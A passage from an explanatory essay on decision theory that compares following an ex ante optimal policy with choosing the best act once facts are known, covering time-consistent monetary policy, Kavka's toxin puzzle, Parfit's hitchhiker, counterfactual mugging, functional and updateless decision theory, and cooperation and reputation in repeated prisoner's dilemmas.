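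A jump in the payoff does not always lead a causal reasoner away from the best policy. Nozick's predictor leaves Box 2 empty for anyone who decides at random, so the chance of a full box drops from 1 to 0 as soon as $r$ falls below 1. Yet an agent who is sure they will one-box, and who has a credence of one half that they are a simulation, still has good causal reason to one-box. The wine case is different because the best policy removes the danger altogether. A causal reasoner who considers drinking just this once, with their policy unchanged, concludes that they would enjoy a harmless glass of wine.

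## Whether to carry out a policy once the facts are known

An agent whose policy is never to drink the wine finds that the bottle in front of them is safe, so keeping to the policy now only means missing a good glass of wine. Similar situations arise outside thought experiments, as when a traveller promises a reward for help and then receives the help, or a government promises not to tax new factories and the factories are then built. In each case, the policy with the highest ex ante value prescribes an act that is no longer the best one, given what the agent now knows. People who agree on all the calculations still disagree about what the agent should do then.

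### Why a government might want its hands tied

According to Fischer (1988), the case for fixed monetary rules looked weak until 1977, because a central bank with discretion could always do what a good rule would require. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, overturned this argument by showing that a policymaker who picks the best action at every date can get worse results than one who is bound to a plan. The committee that awarded them the Nobel Prize (2004) in economics described this as a problem of time consistency that affects tax rates as well as monetary policy. The problem can arise even when the government isn't greedy and its citizens agree. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households.

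The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon later put the inflation version into a very simple form. Let $\pi$ now stand for the inflation rate that the government chooses, and $\pi^e$ for the rate that the public expected when it agreed on wages. The government's utility is

$$U = b(\pi - \pi^e) - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi^2.$$

The first term is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper than planned and firms hire more. The positive number $b$ measures how much the government values this. The second term is the harm done by inflation itself.

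Suppose the government chooses inflation after the public has agreed on wages. It can no longer affect $\pi^e$, so an extra unit of inflation changes utility by $b - \pi$, and the best choice is $\pi = b$ whatever the public expected. The public can do this calculation too, so it expects $b$, and the government gets $-b^2/2$. If the government could instead bind itself before the wage agreements, expectations would match whatever it announced. The first term would vanish, the best rate would be zero, and utility would be 0. But once the public expects zero, choosing $b$ yields $b^2 - b^2/2 = b^2/2$, which is better still. For $b = 2$, with inflation in per cent, the payoffs are as follows.

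| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 2% | 2 | −2 |
| Government chooses 0% | 0 | −4 |

Choosing 2% is better by 2 in each column. Yet a government that everyone knows will choose 2% gets −2, while one that everyone knows will choose 0% gets 0. The four outcomes have the same ranking as those in Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin traces this observation to a 1982 paper by Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter.

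Zero inflation is the best policy only because expectations follow the policy exactly. Suppose instead that each extra point of inflation in the policy raises expected inflation by $k$ points, with $k$ between 0 and 1. Each extra point then changes the ex ante value at a rate of $b(1-k) - \pi$, so the best policy is $\pi = b(1-k)$. If $b = 2$ and $k = 1/2$, the best policy is 1% inflation, but the government still prefers 2% at the moment of choice.

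The government's preferences do not change between the promise and the choice, so this differs from the case of Ulysses. Kydland and Prescott later made the same point about taxes. If a government works out its best tax policy again at a later date, taking past decisions as given, the result differs from the rest of its original plan. A promise of low taxes encourages people to build factories, but once the factories are standing, a tax on them can no longer discourage their construction. Real governments also have reputations to protect, which can partly replace a formal commitment, but a government in its last period of office would not have that reason to keep its promise.

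### Intending to drink a toxin

A central bank can ask the legislature for a binding law, but some agents have no outside way to commit themselves. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described such a case in 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers the agent $1 million for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but has no lasting effects. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in the agent's account by the next morning, several hours before the time to drink, and the agent can keep it without drinking. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would make not drinking expensive.

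Suppose the agent would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness the toxin causes. Someone who intends to drink the toxin and does so comes out $990,000 ahead. Someone who intends to drink it and then doesn't would be $1 million ahead, but it is hard to see how anyone could plan for this. By the afternoon the money is either in the account or not, and drinking can only make the agent ill. An agent who knows at midnight that they will reason this way the next day wishes they intended to drink, but doesn't intend to.

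Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them. They need reasons to do what they intend. If he is right, adopting a policy now and reconsidering it later isn't always possible, even though the two steps happen at different times.

### The driver and the transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take them to the city if they agree to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1 million.

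If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990. The policy of not paying is worth 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000. But once the agent is safe in the city, paying gains them nothing, so neither CDT nor EDT favours it. Agents who follow these theories can foresee this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind.

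Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1 million in Box 2 if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in Box 1. A policy for this problem needs one instruction for a full Box 2 and another for an empty one. If Box 2 is empty, the agent might as well take the $1,000, since the prediction concerned only the other case. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policies that differ over a full Box 2 are worth

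- 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 for leaving the $1,000, and
- 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both boxes.

An agent looking at two full boxes can see that taking both is worth $1,000 more. Greene pointed out that someone who follows EDT will also take both.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but that someone facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told. In the desert story, people picture death, and refusing to pay means cheating a person who saved your life, while in the box story they picture $1,000 going to waste. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which intuition to give up. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker has a moral duty to pay might sensibly say that this duty is the only reason to pay.

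### Paying for a coin toss that went the other way

In all of these cases, the agent who follows through already benefits from the policy, but Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent doesn't. Omega, an honest being that predicts people extremely well, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

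Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950,$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega doesn't need to be very good at this for paying to come out ahead. If it is right with probability $p$ about both kinds of agent, paying has the higher ex ante value whenever $p$ is above 50.5%.

Nesov sets up the case to rule out the easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it never had a chance to sign a contract. The deal will not come up again. The coin is deterministic, so there is no branch of the universe where it landed heads. Handing over the $100 benefits nobody except, in a sense, a person who might have existed.

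A symmetric version makes refusal look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. If Omega predicts perfectly, agents who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, and agents who never pay get nothing. But an agent who is asked for the $100 can still reason that the $10,000 depends on what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and that paying now won't change it.

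### Adopting the policy but acting on present facts

The simplest position is that a policy can be worth adopting even if the acts it requires are not worth performing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who has a ruinous secret and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay anyway. As he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is an intuition he can't prove from premises his opponents would accept.

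MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, states a principle behind such intuitions, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain about the state of the world and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most, and should need no theory of probability to do so. He illustrates this with Bomb, a case in which the agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she would have kept the box empty if she had predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent will never meet another predictor or another person.

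The policy of taking Right always costs $100. Under the policy of taking Left, the agent faces a bomb only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of $10^{-24}$. Taking Left therefore has the higher ex ante value for anyone who values their life at less than $10^{26}$ dollars. But an agent with this policy who actually sees the bomb must still take Left and die to save $100.

MacAskill's version of the story does not specify what the agent sees in the predictor's simulation. As one reader of the essay pointed out, if the simulated agent sees no bomb, the best policy can be to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) fixes this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In the revised case, the best policy does conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs.

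MacAskill thinks policies matter, and proposes applying causal decision theory separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. On this view, it can be right to defect and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates. These judgements don't contradict each other, because one is about an act and the other is about a disposition.

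Schwarz explains why a good plan can consist of acts that nobody should perform. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which an agent makes two choices. First, they take either an opaque box alone or both that box and an empty one. The opaque box contains $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that they would take it alone. Then they bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Two of the four possible plans show how a good plan can consist of such acts.

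| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take two boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan is better by $50 in each column. But when the agent comes to bet, they are confident that the predictor was right and should bet on that. Knowing this, they can reasonably take one box first, even though this means carrying out the plan that looks worse. Schwarz replies that comparing the rows assumes the agent can change both choices at once, which they never can. At the first stage, the agent should treat the later bet as if someone else were making it.

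This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that CDT must give the same answer for a plan as for its parts. Whether it also supports ignoring ex ante value is less clear. If the predictor is 99% accurate, people who follow the first plan gain $123 on average, while people who follow the second lose $23. The first plan looked worse only because the table holds the prediction fixed while the plan changes. So in this example, choosing step by step happens to lead to the policy with the higher average payoff.

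The toxin puzzle is a more awkward problem for this position. Someone committed to acting on present facts knows that they won't drink the toxin, so they can't form the intention that would earn them the money. Schwarz's answer to a related problem is to change what people care about. A victim who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer maximises utility by refusing to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave them alone. Similarly, someone who hates breaking a resolution more than a day's illness can sincerely intend to drink the toxin. Schwarz thinks that a causal reasoner who cares about others would do well in a world like ours, where transparent-box cases are very rare. His account seems right about how people keep promises, but the original agent, who lacks this aversion to breaking resolutions, still can't get the million dollars.

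Timing is a further limitation, as in the case of the predictor who used the agent's DNA. Soares and Fallenstein give an example involving a computer program that has become rich by trading shares. A researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident of payment. With advance notice, a program that follows CDT should rewrite itself to refuse. But suppose the researcher has already copied the program's original code and will use the copy to predict whether the program rewrites itself. Under CDT, the program must treat that prediction as beyond its control, so rewriting itself would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million if the virus is released. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the program might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

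### Keeping to a plan that was worth adopting

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought that an agent who has good reason to adopt a plan could also have good reason to carry it out. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people in prisoner's dilemmas. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for them, given what others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they expect to cooperate too, even when they could gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else.

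Whether constraint benefits a person depends on how well people can tell who is constrained. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0. Half the population is constrained, two constrained people recognise each other 80% of the time, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained person 10% of the time. In all other meetings, both people defect. A constrained person then averages 0.6 when meeting another constrained person and 0.3 when meeting a straightforward maximiser, or 0.45 overall. A straightforward maximiser averages about 0.37 overall. If straightforward maximisers could fool constrained people 40% of the time, constrained people would average 0.40 and straightforward maximisers about 0.47, so constraint would no longer be an advantage. More generally, if a fraction $r$ of people are constrained, constraint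 is an advantage only if the chance of mutual recognition is more than $1 + 1/r$ times the chance of being fooled.

MacAskill could agree up to this point. Gauthier goes further and says that if it is rational to have a disposition, the acts that express it are rational too. Critics such as Parfit rejected this step, since there can be good reasons to make oneself irrational. Someone threatened by a robber might do well to take a drug that makes them immune to threats, but that wouldn't make their actions under its influence rational.

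McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that someone who knows they will abandon a plan has to settle for a worse plan or pay for a commitment device. Such a hitchhiker might need a friend to hold a deposit, and the friend might charge $50. A "resolute" chooser carries out the plan because they adopted it, which saves the $50. McClennen therefore gave up the principle that the value of an act depends only on what can still happen, and with it the subtree perfectness that made backward induction work. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise object to commitment devices because these devices take foresight and money.

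The savings are real, but they go to people who can be resolute. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has already been rescued without paying the $50 charge for a deposit, and breaking the promise would not reinstate that charge.

Gauthier later narrowed his view. In a 1994 article, he argued that a person should continue with a plan if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. This test distinguishes between cases that look alike when judged only by their ex ante value. In the comparison below, inflation again has $b = 2$, and the table shows how the predictions turned out.

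| Situation | Cost of following through | Compared with not having had the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The public expects zero inflation | 2 | Better by 2 |
| The toxin money has arrived | $10,000 | Better by $990,000 |
| The hitchhiker is in the city | $1,000 | Better by $999,000 |
| Both transparent boxes are full | $1,000 | Better by $999,000 |
| Omega's coin landed tails | $100 | Worse by $100 |
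| There is a bomb in Left | A life, less $100 | Worse by a life, less $100 |

By this test, the agent should follow through in the first four cases but not in the last two. People should also keep promises that worked and not carry out threats that failed, which matches common opinion fairly well. But an agent who is known to use the test won't collect Omega's $10,000 when the coin lands heads, and their threats won't deter anyone who understands it. In these games, a policy of making exceptions for bad luck has a lower ex ante value than a policy of always following through.

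### Choosing as if the facts were still open

An updateless agent asks which policy had the best ex ante value and then does what that policy prescribes for their situation, even if they have been unlucky and never made a plan. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents this as a single promise, made as early as possible, always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It argues that MacAskill's separate evaluation of dispositions falls short in Nesov's case, because once the agent knows that the coin landed tails and could never have landed heads, a disposition to pay looks as bad as paying. The essay concedes that whether anyone could keep such a promise in front of a bomb is an open question about psychology.

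Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, made the idea more exact. He treats the agent as a procedure that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output, and he treats each way the world might be as a program that uses this procedure. In Nesov's game, the program has two branches. If the coin lands tails, the program runs the agent's procedure on the input "Omega asks for $100". If it lands heads, Omega works out what the procedure would return on that same input. A single output therefore determines what happens in both branches. The agent adds up the utilities of the branches, weighted by their original probabilities, and finds that "pay" is the better output. It never discards the heads branch, even though its input shows that the coin landed tails.

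Updateless agents can still learn from experience. In Dai's example, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and scores better for more accurate probabilities. The best policy is to report the share of red balls among those that remain, which is also what ordinary updating gives. MacAskill objected that an agent who judged acts by their old beliefs would have to choose an avocado sandwich if they had once expected to prefer it, even after discovering that they prefer hummus. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless choice, replied that "eat whichever you turn out to prefer" is one of the available policies and has a higher ex ante value than "always eat avocado". Updateless agents depart from ordinary updating only if what they do after one observation affects what happens after another.

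Soares and Fallenstein distinguish this idea from a second, that identical procedures must give identical outputs. Functional decision theory (FDT) emphasises the second idea. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure returned a certain output, and supposes that everything computing the same procedure would return that output too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators working on the same sum, where anyone who sees the answer on one can infer the answer on the other, even if neither affects the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) brought the theory into a leading philosophy journal.

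Its defenders rely on three arguments of unequal strength. The first is that people would commit to leaving the $1,000 if they had notice, so it should be rational to behave as if they had committed. Gauthier's critics would reject this for the same reason as before. The second is that a rational agent should never expect information to harm them. Yet someone following EDT would pay for a blindfold that hides whether Box 2 is full, because EDT recommends one-boxing only if they can't see inside. This counts against EDT but not CDT, since a causal reasoner who arrives after the prediction takes both boxes with or without the blindfold. The third, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most important, is that agents who follow FDT get more utility.

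Schwarz replies that this depends on which people one compares. Those who pay do better among people already facing a blackmailer, but those who would refuse may do better among people in general because they seldom face one. This also doesn't show that FDT wins in every environment, since somebody might set out to punish its followers. Defenders answer that such a world is unfair. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who accepts FDT, and a reader responds that one could write a law like that against any theory. MacAskill complains that nobody has properly defined which problems are fair. One could define them as problems in which the agent's policy is the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff. It would then be true almost by definition that an agent who picks the best policy does best on average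 in fair problems, and this wouldn't persuade anyone who cares about the case in front of them.

FDT also has difficulties that updateless choice doesn't share. If a procedure returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returned "two boxes" is like supposing that a false sum is true. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a contradiction. MacAskill adds that many predictors don't run the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by checking passports, and FDT would then presumably favour two-boxing. He also doubts whether there is always a fact about which procedure a physical object is running. A foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't might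 be computing something different, or its minus sign might mean "positive".

In one of Schwarz's examples, someone is deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make their life miserable, but they believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if they follow FDT, they have the child and are miserable. Nobody rewards them based on a prediction of their choice, and their choice can't affect their father's.

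Demski responds to criticisms like MacAskill's by falling back on the plainest form of updateless choice, in which a single agent plays a game with known rules and probabilities. The "best" policy is then the one with the highest ex ante value. The agent can compare policies without supposing anything impossible, because the rules specify how the payoffs vary with the policy.

### Are the two sides answering different questions?

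If "best policy" and "best act" are both well defined, perhaps there is nothing left to argue about. Halperin thinks Newcomb's problem has no answer until somebody specifies when the agent is choosing. In Halperin's view, an agent who can commit before the prediction should commit to one box, and an agent choosing afterwards should take two. Macroeconomists have worked with pairs of answers like this since Kydland and Prescott without needing a new theory of rationality.

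Halperin suspects that the rival theories rely on an unstated assumption that agents can commit in advance. If two people submit computer programs that play a game for them, and each program can read the other, cooperation becomes much easier, partly because neither person can rewrite their program after seeing the other's. Halperin suggests that the most charitable reading of the project is as a search for a decision theory that never runs into time inconsistency, but adds that its supporters don't describe it that way. Some now do; LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces the theory as a response to this problem. Halperin considers the search hopeless and would rather change the rules and incentives that agents face, as legislatures do when they make a central bank independent.

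Halperin's proposal is an attractive way to end the dispute and may be all a central bank needs, but it is less neutral than it sounds. A hitchhiker who has read Halperin and is standing at the cash machine still has to decide whether to pay, and Halperin's answer at that point is the same as Schwarz's. The proposal assumes that the agent at the later time should count only what they can still change, which Gauthier, McClennen and Dai deny.

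Demski, in *Coherent Care*, attacks the idea of two separate questions more directly. He distinguishes a decision point from a decision problem. A decision point is an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at one moment. Someone who sees decision theory as a source of advice will naturally take this as the whole problem and ask which act to recommend, but someone who wants to design an agent needs to know what happens when a certain way of deciding meets a certain situation. For Demski, a decision problem is therefore a function that takes a complete decision procedure and returns a world, along with the utility the agent got. The function may call the procedure at several decision points, including some that a predictor only imagines.

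One can test any procedure on the problem with transparent boxes. The predictor first asks the procedure what it would do if both boxes were full, and fills Box 2 according to the answer. The procedure then chooses from the resulting boxes. A procedure that leaves the $1,000 ends up far richer on average than one that takes both boxes. Halperin's two times of choice become two steps in a single problem, and the procedure gets one score for both. By this standard, one-boxing and paying Omega are the better choices.

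Some familiar cases also describe problems that certain agents could never face with accurate beliefs. In a case similar to Nozick's gene case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. An agent who follows causal decision theory smokes whether or not they have the lesion, so they would be wrong to believe that the statistics about smokers apply to them. Demski thinks one shouldn't criticise a decision procedure for how it handles such a problem.

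The test works well against the claim that policies and acts have no common standard, since "it depends on when you ask" isn't much help to an engineer who has to choose one procedure to install. The test is less decisive for a person who is already at the cash machine. Lewis held that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't fully know their own minds, and such people may want to know what to do now, however they got there. Demski replies that an agent is more than a series of moments, because its decisions share a purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. This is a reason to want the planner and the person who acts to agree, but it doesn't by itself show that the planner's choice should be followed whenever they disagree, particularly if what the agent cares about is the world in which the coin has actually landed.

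The result also depends on how accurate beliefs are defined, and Demski considers two definitions. Under the first, the agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities given what they observe, but a predictor may consult the procedure about an observation that never takes place. This definition favours updateless choice. Under the second, even an imagined agent must have accurate beliefs, so someone who seems to see a full box must allow that they may exist only in the predictor's imagination. An agent who updates can then find good reason to leave the $1,000, like the causal reasoner who suspected they were a simulation. Demski prefers the first definition because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could come to believe the two are equally general.

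### Where the original probabilities come from

Demski also concedes a drawback. Each problem that meets his first definition has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them. To calculate ex ante values, the agent needs a prior, meaning the probabilities that applied before any observations. The problem supplies the agent's current beliefs but not the prior, so the prior has to be built into the procedure. An agent using CDT or EDT doesn't need this prior and can start from its current beliefs, although CDT also requires beliefs about causes.

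A reader of Nesov's essay proposed adding No-mega, who is as honest and perceptive as Omega, but gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega, and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability $q$ and otherwise play Omega's game. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1-q)$ and refusing is worth $10,000q$, so paying is the better policy only if $q$ is below about 33%. When Omega then appears and asks for the $100, an agent who updates can ignore No-mega. An updateless agent still has to consider how likely No-mega seemed before anyone appeared, because the answer they give Omega also determines whether No-mega would have rewarded them.

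In a puzzle, the author can stipulate the prior probability, but in life it is often unclear what that probability was, or even which moment counts as "before". Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of $\pi$ instead of a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is odd. An agent whose prior gives even and odd equal chances should pay. An agent whose prior already includes all of arithmetic assigns zero probability to the digit being even, so for that agent paying is worth −$100 from the start. Demski regards which mathematical truths the prior should contain as one of the main unsolved problems for updateless choice.

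The difficulty gets worse if the agent later acquires concepts that its prior could not express, because the prior then assigns no probabilities to the possibilities that now matter. Demski suggests that an agent could keep a prior alongside its current beliefs and revise both as it learns to describe the world differently. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents using several versions of updateless decision theory would keep their properties over time. But an agent that revises its prior must decide which discoveries are new ways of describing the world and which are facts it had agreed to ignore, such as how the coin landed.

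## Repeated games: when others respond to how one plays

Omega rewards people for what they would have done, but in ordinary life people more often benefit from a policy because others see what they do and respond to it. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet over many rounds and can base each move on all the earlier rounds. An agent that considers only the current round does badly in many of these games, but looking ahead to later rounds fixes much of the problem, as it does with the shopkeeper's regular customer.

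### The threat of permanent defection

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more in each column, so in a single round both players defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

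Now suppose they play again and again, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can stand for impatience, or for the probability that there will be another round. One policy for this game is grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Against an opponent with this policy, cooperating throughout is worth

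$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

Defecting now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both values by $1-\delta$ shows that cooperation is at least as good when $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, or $\delta \ge 0.5$. With a discount factor of 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. With 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67. The players would also carry out the threat. Once both expect permanent defection, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

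The threat stops working if both players know which round will be the last. Suppose the game has exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. They can foresee this in the ninth round, and nothing they do then will change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and they finish with 10 points each instead of 30. A game that continues after each round with a probability of 0.9 also lasts ten rounds on average, but its players never know which round is the last, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

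### Cooperation by looking ahead

In a game without a fixed end, a player could switch to infinitely many other policies, but the one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check them all. If players discount the future, their policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, could gain by changing one act and then returning to their policy. This is the "no single improvement" property from the walker's case, applied to each player in turn while the others' policies stay fixed.

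Two grim-trigger players pass the test when $\delta$ is at least 0.5, but two tit-for-tat players do not. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.8 and one player has just defected by mistake. If the other retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, and the retaliator will get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 13.9. Cooperating this once would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 15, so it is not in the player's interest to carry out the punishment that tit-for-tat prescribes.

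In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every act is the best one available once the agent has counted all its later effects. A player who cooperates under the threat of permanent defection is therefore maximising each decision. Someone who defects at $\delta = 0.6$ because 5 is more than 3 counts only the immediate payoff, which is the same mistake the walker makes by refusing to buy a newspaper because it costs money today. The cooperating player gives up nothing overall, unlike the person who pays Omega, because the benefit of cooperating is still to come.

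### Too many equilibria

A player with foresight can work out how to respond to another player's policy, but not which pair of policies the two will end up with. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a subgame-perfect equilibrium with any pair of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than this minimum.

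Some possible arrangements are very unfair. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in every second round. Their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, a discount factor of 0.85 is high enough to keep both players to it, because even the exploited player prefers 1.5 to the 1 from permanent defection. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

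A player can't escape mutual defection by choosing a better policy alone. Against someone who always defects, grim trigger earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worse than defecting throughout. Two players who could choose their policies together would pick cooperation, but a player choosing alone has to judge how likely the other is to cooperate.

Let $x$ be the probability that the other follows grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise they always defect. With a discount factor of 0.6, the two policies are worth

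$$\text{grim trigger: } 7.5x + 1.5(1-x), \qquad \text{always defect: } 6.5x + 2.5(1-x).$$

With a discount factor of 0.6, grim trigger is the better choice only if $x$ is above one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is better whenever $x$ is above 1/17, or about 6%. At 0.5, the lowest discount factor at which cooperation is an equilibrium, grim trigger does as well as defection only if the player is certain that the other will cooperate. Economists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to follow either policy. With these payoffs, that requires a discount factor of at least 0.6.

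The calculation also assumes that the other player can't leave. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) consider players who can leave at any time and start again with a stranger who knows nothing of their past. A player could then defect against one new partner after another and collect 5 each time. Berker and Conitzer show that the best stable plans begin with a "hazing" period of lower payoffs, which everyone has to repeat with each new partner, and then move permanently to the best mutual outcome.

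In the game above, one round of mutual defection at the start is not enough to sustain cooperation. A serial defector would get 1 and then 5 from each partner, an average of 3, and would get the 5 before a faithful partner could make up the difference. Two rounds of mutual defection reduce the average to 7/3, and cooperation then holds with any discount factor above about 0.62. Three rounds would also work but would waste another 2 points per player. The choice is between complete plans, since nobody gains by departing alone from any of them.

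### Building a reputation

A patient player can sometimes do more than hope for a good equilibrium. In the earlier inflation example, the government wanted to choose 2% inflation after the public had agreed on wages. If it does this every year and everyone expects it, its payoff is −2 a year, compared with 0 if it could bind itself to zero inflation. Suppose these are the only two rates available, and each year's wage-setters care only about predicting that year's rate correctly. Suppose they also think there is a 1% chance that the government is an unusual kind that chooses zero every year, no matter what.

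An ordinary government can imitate the unusual kind. The public expects 2% only if it gives zero inflation a probability of one half or less. So each time it expects 2% and sees zero, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the government is the unusual kind at least doubles. After six such surprises, it has risen from 1% to at least 64%, and the public must then expect zero. The government's payoff is −4 in each surprise year and 0 in every other year of imitation.

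With a discount factor of 0.95, imitation is therefore worth at least −21.2 in total, even if all six surprises come at the start, whereas choosing 2% for ever, with a public that expects it, is worth −40. A less patient government might not find a reputation worth building. With a discount factor of 0.8, imitation guarantees only −14.8, while choosing 2% for ever is worth −10.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general result of this kind in 1989. Suppose a patient player meets a series of short-lived opponents, who think there is some chance, however small, that the player always performs a certain act. Then the player's average payoff in any equilibrium can't be much lower than it would be if the player had publicly committed to that act. Any shortfall approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

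The proof compares policies. The government can always imitate, so no equilibrium can give it less than imitation would guarantee. But carrying out an equilibrium policy never requires the government to act against its interests. It keeps inflation low because doing so affects what people expect next year, and in a known final year it would choose 2%. An updateless government whose policy the public could foresee would choose zero even in that year.

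Reputation has limits even for patient players. Someone who plays the prisoner's dilemma against a stream of strangers, each of whom plays only once, gains nothing from being known as a cooperator, because each stranger does better by defecting anyway. But two players who face each other repeatedly can cooperate in equilibrium for part of a game whose length they know, if they are a little unsure which policies the other might follow or what the other wants. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit this 1982 result to David Kreps and colleagues.

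### Two ways to regret a choice

An agent that doesn't know the other players' policies has to learn from experience, so it matters how the agent judges its past play. Computer scientists often use regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Ordinary regret, also called external regret, compares the agent's result with that of repeating the best single act throughout, assuming the other players' moves would have stayed the same. Policy regret accounts for how the other players would have reacted to the alternative.

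The two measures can give opposite verdicts. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds, without discounting, against an opponent who follows tit-for-tat.

| Agent's policy | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 200 | 2 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 198 |

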